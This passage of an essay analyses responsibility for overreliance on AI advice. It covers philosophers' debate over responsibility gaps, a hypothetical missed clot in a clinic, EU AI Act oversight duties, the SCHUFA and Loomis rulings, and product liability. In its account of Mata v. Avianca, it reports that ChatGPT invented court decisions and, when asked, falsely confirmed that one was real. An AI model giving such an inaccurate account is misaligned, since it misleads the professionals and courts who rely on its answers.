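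Other philosophers doubt that there is a gap, or that it matters. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, treats these as separate positions. Daniel Tigard takes the first in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, arguing that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with new technology. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), challenges believers in the gap to specify when it occurs and why it matters.

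Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that there are gaps in responsibility. They compare them to the collapse of a bridge whose builders took every reasonable precaution, where society accepts that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have long-established standards for a safe bridge, but people still disagree about what counts as reasonable care with AI. They also don't want to leave that question to the engineers.

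In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher even welcomes some responsibility gaps. When every option is bad, as when two dying patients need the last bed, a machine might spare people the burden of choosing. That doesn't apply to the missed clot, because sending the woman to hospital was the right choice.

Kiener (2024) takes the opposite view to Matthias. He thinks AI creates an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. In the clinic, these might include the manager who allowed two minutes per patient, the official who bought the software and the developer who tested it. Whether each deserves blame depends on what they knew and could have changed. If they had all taken reasonable care, the missed clot would be like the collapsed bridge. But the doctor's innocence alone doesn't show that there is a responsibility gap.

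Kiener's view also reveals a limitation of the experiments in which participants divided 100 points of responsibility. On that scale, one person's share can grow only if another's shrinks, but blame doesn't have to work that way. If two people each ignore a fire alarm that either could have answered, neither can halve her own blame by pointing out that the other ignored it too.

### The notice she didn't read

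Suppose the hospital did send a notice about patients under 30, but the doctor deleted it unread. When she saw the patient, she didn't know the recommendation was unreliable. Philosophers often deal with such cases by tracing, which means looking for an earlier choice that explains why the person later lacked control or knowledge. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but people blame him because he chose to drink before driving. If the doctor is to blame for not knowing about the weakness, her ignorance doesn't excuse her.

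Tracing works only if the doctor could have read the notice and foreseen that skipping it might harm a patient, and if reading it would have changed what she did. She has little defence if the subject line was "Clot warning: patients under 30", but a better one if it was "Release notes 4.2" and arrived with 60 other emails. If the patient had been 50, deleting the notice would still have been careless, but that carelessness wouldn't explain the missed clot, because the warning covered only patients under 30.

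Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply similar reasoning to people with more power. They argue that a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough is culpable if the car kills someone, because he "could and should have known better". They are less sure about the technology's developers, who have less say in such decisions.

Complacency is harder to trace to an earlier choice that someone can be blamed for. A doctor who has seen a thousand good recommendations may gradually stop looking closely without ever deciding to. Experiments suggest that most people in her position would do the same, so the hospital can predict her complacency and plan for it.

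### Mistakes that a manager can predict

This suggests that an organisation is responsible for overreliance when it could have foreseen the problem and feasibly reduced it, but did nothing. Both conditions are necessary, because an organisation can't prepare for harm it couldn't have foreseen and has no reason to act differently if nothing better was feasible.

Suppose the hospital runs many such clinics, which see 100,000 patients a year. The software makes a mistake on 3,000 of them. Doctors catch a third of these mistakes with two minutes per patient, and would catch three-quarters with ten.

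| Patients | Wrong recommendations | Missed in two minutes | Missed in ten minutes | Extra time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 under 30 | 1,200 | 800 | 300 | about 1,300 hours |
| 90,000 aged 30 or over | 1,800 | 1,200 | 450 | 12,000 hours |

A manager with these figures knows that doctors will accept about 2,000 wrong recommendations next year, while the doctor treating one patient knows only that the software is probably right. The 3 per cent error rate that helps to excuse the doctor therefore gives the manager a reason to act. If he has never measured how many mistakes his doctors catch, he can't claim that the number they missed surprised him, because researchers have described automation bias since the 1990s and a hospital can test its own staff.

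The 2,000 missed errors don't show that the hospital was wrong to use the software. Without it, doctors working at the same speed would make about 15,000 mistakes. But for less than the working year of one additional doctor, the hospital could give everyone under 30 a ten-minute examination and catch 500 more errors. It would be hard to justify not doing this. Extending it to everyone else would take about seven more doctors to catch another 750, and a hospital without the money or the staff may have a good excuse. (These figures leave out right recommendations that doctors would wrongly reject after a longer examination.)

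The developer's responsibility depends on the same two questions. If the developer knew that the software was unreliable for people under 30 and kept this from the hospital, neither the manager nor the doctor could have acted on it, and most of the blame belongs to the developer. If the developer told the hospital clearly, more of the blame belongs to the manager.

None of this automatically excuses the doctor. If she read the notice, had a free scan slot and still sent the woman home without a second look, she is to blame, even if the manager is too. But warning doctors to take special care with one patient in ten, without giving them extra time or scans, mostly protects the hospital. Fair blame requires both knowledge and control, and the warning gives doctors only the knowledge.

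### Would excusing doctors make them careless?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people have less reason to prevent harm if they can always avoid blame for it. A doctor who knows she can blame the software may stop looking at her patients. Some evidence suggests that people can try harder when they have a reason to. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, participants rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers when they were given rewards and feedback.

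But blame can only improve what a person can change. If a doctor can't tell which recommendations are wrong, the threat of blame won't help her find them. It may also push her towards whichever choice is easier to defend, as it may have done with the bail judges facing reelection. Blaming doctors for what they can't change also takes pressure off the managers who decide how much time doctors have.

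The objection is more serious when nobody can tell afterwards whether a doctor was careful. Suppose one doctor examines the patient, finds no reason to doubt the recommendation and accepts it, while another accepts it without examining the patient. If the records show only that both clicked "accept", a rule that excuses the first will also excuse the second.

A hospital could deal with this by reviewing a doctor's habits as well as the case that went wrong. Suppose it looks at how she treated the last hundred patients under 30 she saw after reading the notice, when she could have examined them for longer. If she examined 95 of them carefully and missed something in one of the other five, she probably made an ordinary slip. If she accepted each of the hundred recommendations within ten seconds, she was careless every time, including in the 88 or so cases where the software was right.

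## How does the law divide responsibility among user, deployer and developer?

Courts and regulators decide whether a software developer broke the law and who should compensate an injured patient. A hospital can discipline a careless doctor, but it can't settle those questions. Some legal rules bind companies before anyone is harmed, and others let an injured person claim money afterwards.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, mainly does the former. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The Act calls the developer the "provider". The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Article 26* includes a company that has someone else build a system and sells it under its own name.

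### Who must do what under the AI Act

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires developers to supply a high-risk system in a way that lets the person overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. That person must also be able to "remain aware" of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on the output. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers.

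| Party | Main duties on oversight |
|---|---|
| Developer | Build oversight measures into the system where feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out |
| Deployer | Follow the instructions, choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and suspend and report it if it seems to present a risk |
| Employee who oversees the system | None of her own in these two articles |

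A doctor employed by a clinic therefore can't breach either article by accepting a wrong recommendation. If she runs her own practice, she is also the deployer and has the deployer's duties.

The duty about automation bias is narrow. A doctor who is aware that she may rely too much on a system still doesn't know which of its recommendations are wrong. In Qazi's 2025 trial, planted errors misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI.

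The two articles also deal separately with causes of overreliance that act together. The developer designs the screen, but the clinic decides how many patients a doctor sees in an hour. If the developer's instructions specified ten minutes per patient, the clinic would have to follow them. If the instructions don't mention time, someone would have to argue that the "necessary support" in Article 26 includes enough time, and the article doesn't define that phrase.

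The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But the rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A second check adds less if both people trust the machine. If each independently misses half of the false matches, a quarter get past both, but half do if the second person simply agrees with the first.

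### Proving that oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether an organisation meets these requirements. An auditor could use a checklist to see whether the overseer has been told about her tendency to trust the system too much, has been trained, and has a stop button. Or researchers could observe overseers using the system and measure how many of its errors they catch.

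A clinic could easily pass the checklist and do badly in the experiment. Suppose researchers put 60 wrong recommendations among past cases and the clinic's doctors catch 20, or 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 23 to 46 per cent. Article 14 sets no pass mark, so it is unclear whether catching a third is enough. The researchers would also have to count the correct recommendations that the doctors rejected.

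Such tests need experts and money, and Langer and colleagues point out that the results from one workplace may not apply to another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat them, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with an experiment where the checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that a stop button exists without showing whether anyone would press it in time.

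Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could later defend whatever it did as the best possible option. Standards bodies are still working on the details, and the Commission must issue guidelines covering Articles 14 and 26. Neither article expressly requires the evidence that Green wanted public agencies to produce before adopting an algorithm.

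### Duties that start in 2027 and 2028

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as employment, credit and law enforcement. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains.

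Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private clinic could therefore buy diagnostic software in July 2028 and use it for years without Article 14 or Article 26 applying.

The Omnibus also weakened a separate training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge.

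The rules for medical devices may change again. The industry wanted AI devices to follow medical-device law alone, but the Omnibus kept them under the AI Act's high-risk rules, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026). A separate Commission proposal from December 2025, which is not yet law, would make medical-device law the main framework. Osborne Clarke explains that the AI Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to these devices directly. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements, Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices.

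### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Where an organisation uses the contract or consent exception, the person must at least be able to contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

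If a human click were enough to exempt a decision from Article 22, almost any company could avoid the rule. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) faced a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the weight of each factor secret and said its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case worried that nobody would then owe her a full explanation, because SCHUFA hadn't made the decision and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

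The CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making* adds that the CJEU saw a risk that companies would get round Article 22 if calculating a score counted only as preparation for a decision. Both the agency and the lender therefore have duties under Article 22, though the CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

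Under this ruling, the more a lender relies on a score, the more responsibility the score's producer takes on. But the judgment sets no percentage threshold for "drawing strongly" on a score, and a high rate of agreement between lender and score can be ambiguous, as it was in the bail courts. A court would learn more from how long a loan officer spent on each file and whether she had any information beyond the score.

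The ruling could affect many systems besides credit scoring. Hamburg's data protection commissioner pointed out on the day of the judgment that organisations often use AI to prepare decisions in a similar way, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

### A risk score at sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court was more willing to accept a decision-maker's account of how much a score had influenced the decision. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. At sentencing, the trial judge mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the developer kept its method secret.

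The court upheld the sentence. It said judges may consider COMPAS scores, but not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must carry written warnings, including that the score is based on data about groups and that some studies had raised doubts about whether such scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

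The trial judge had said that he would have passed the same sentence without the score. He may have been right, but nobody can observe what he would have decided without seeing it. Requiring judges to give other reasons doesn't solve this problem, because a judge who has seen a high score can usually find something in a defendant's record to justify a severe sentence. A written warning is also unlikely to make much difference, since general warnings had weak and mixed effects in experiments.

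### Lawyers who cited cases that didn't exist

Judges have been much less forgiving of lawyers who rely on AI. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger sued an airline over an injury. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, did research with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. When Schwartz asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT answered that it was. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the court filing without checking the cases.

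The judge in New York fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He also ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but held that lawyers must make sure what they file is accurate. The lawyers had made things worse by standing by the invented cases after the airline and the court could not find them.

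Many similar cases have followed, and the penalties vary widely. The $15,000 fine that Leib and colleagues cite was only a recommendation, and a district judge reduced it to $6,000 in May 2025. Two months later, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines weren't deterring lawyers, so she publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case. In September 2025, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free* after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. England's High Court warned in *Ayinde* (2025) that lawyers who cite invented cases could face contempt proceedings.

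Invented citations can mislead judges too. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a retired judge appointed to handle part of the case wrote that a brief had persuaded or at least interested him, until he looked up the authorities it cited and found that some didn't exist. He ordered the law firms responsible to pay about $31,000.

Courts hold lawyers responsible for these errors mainly because of a duty that predates AI. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a proper basis. The judge penalised LoDuca even though he had trusted a colleague and hadn't used ChatGPT himself.

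Checking citations is also quick. A lawyer who spends two minutes on each can find out in an hour whether 30 cited cases exist, which is far less work than redoing the research. If she doesn't check, her opponent and the court have to. She could have found the error and had a clear duty to look for it, so relying on a chatbot is a poor excuse.

This reasoning applies less well to the doctor with two minutes for each patient, because she cannot look up in a database whether this patient has a blood clot. Even for lawyers, checking takes longer when a chatbot cites a real case but describes it wrongly, because they have to read the decision. Courts expect them to do that too.

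### Suing over the missed clot

Suppose the walk-in clinic from the last section is a private one in Ireland, where both judge-made negligence law and EU rules apply. Its software is a medical device that went on sale in 2027. The patient with the missed clot could sue three parties, but she would have to prove something different against each.

| Legal route | Against whom | What someone must prove | How overreliance matters |
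|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The doctor | She fell below the professional standard and this caused the injury | Accepting the recommendation may have been careless |
| Negligence | The clinic | It organised the work carelessly and this caused the injury | The clinic may have left doctors no time to check |
| Product liability | The developer | The software was defective and this caused the injury | The developer could have foreseen that doctors would follow wrong advice |
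| AI Act | The developer or the clinic | A breach of the Act, with no need to prove injury | The oversight measures may have been inadequate |

Under *Dunne v National Maternity Hospital* (1989), an Irish doctor is negligent only if no doctor of equal standing and skill, taking ordinary care, would have acted as she did. Following common practice is no defence if the practice has obvious defects. On the original facts, the doctor would probably win, because other careful doctors with two minutes would also have sent the patient home. If the patient had mentioned an earlier clot, expert witnesses could testify that any careful doctor would have asked for a scan, whatever the software recommended.

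The patient may have a better claim against the clinic if it knew that doctors needed more time. She would have to prove that the doctor would probably have found the clot in a longer examination. In the last section's figures, doctors given ten minutes per examination would catch 500 of the 800 errors they otherwise miss in patients under 30. That is 62.5 per cent, which is enough if she only has to prove that this was more likely than not.

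If a longer examination would have caught only 200 of the 800, the figure would be 25 per cent and the claim would normally fail, though Irish courts have sometimes compensated patients for a lost chance of better treatment. A court would also want evidence about this patient's leg and whether treatment that day would have kept the clot from reaching her lungs.

In the United States, a doctor's liability usually depends on what a reasonably careful doctor in the same field would have done in the circumstances. Departing from ordinary care counts against a doctor who follows unusual advice from an AI and harms a patient, while the standard tends to protect one who rejects unusual advice that was right and gives ordinary care instead. Doctors therefore have a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which makes underreliance more likely. That could change once expert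 witnesses testify that careful doctors consult AI. Juries often decide what was reasonable, so the reactions that researchers study in mock jurors could also affect the outcome.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove by letting courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

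The proposal would have done little for this patient anyway. Its preamble excluded harm resulting from a human decision when the AI had only given advice, on the ground that such harm can be traced to the human. But tracing the harm to the doctor's click doesn't show what she would have decided without the advice.

### The claim against the developer

The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects, so the patient doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. EU countries had to write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that go on the market after that date, while the 1985 rules still apply to earlier ones.

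The software is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong recommendation doesn't prove this. Overall, the software makes far fewer mistakes than doctors working alone at the same speed, so the patient's lawyers would do better to focus on people under 30, for whom it is wrong 12 times in 100, compared with twice in 100 for everyone else. Their case would be stronger if the developer hadn't warned of this difference.

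Overreliance can also help the patient's case against the developer. A court must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, and a developer that sells to busy clinics can expect doctors to approve many recommendations without much checking. The directive also doesn't let a third party's mistake, such as the doctor's, reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The developer can still try to recover some of the money from the clinic under national law.

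The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect in secret software. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the software was defective if the developer refuses. It must also presume a defect if the patient shows that the software broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. The developer can try to rebut either presumption. Article 14 seems likely to count as such a rule. If it does, poor oversight design could help the patient win compensation, but only where the article applies to the software.

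In most American states, a device manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor instead of the patient. A notice that the software often misses clots in young people could therefore protect the developer from a claim about inadequate warnings, even if the clinic gave doctors no time to act on it.

### A complaint under the AI Act

Where the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the patient could complain to a national authority. The authority could fine the developer or the clinic up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for a small company). She would receive none of this money, because the Act does not create a right to compensation. In this case, the authority probably couldn't act under Article 14 or 26, because the software went on sale before August 2028. Those duties would apply only if its design changed significantly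 afterwards.

If they did apply, the clinic would have to keep any of the system's automatic logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Those logs might show how long the doctor looked at the recommendation before accepting it. An Irish patient usually has two years to sue for a personal injury, so the clinic might have deleted the logs before her claim arrived, unless another law required it to keep them longer.
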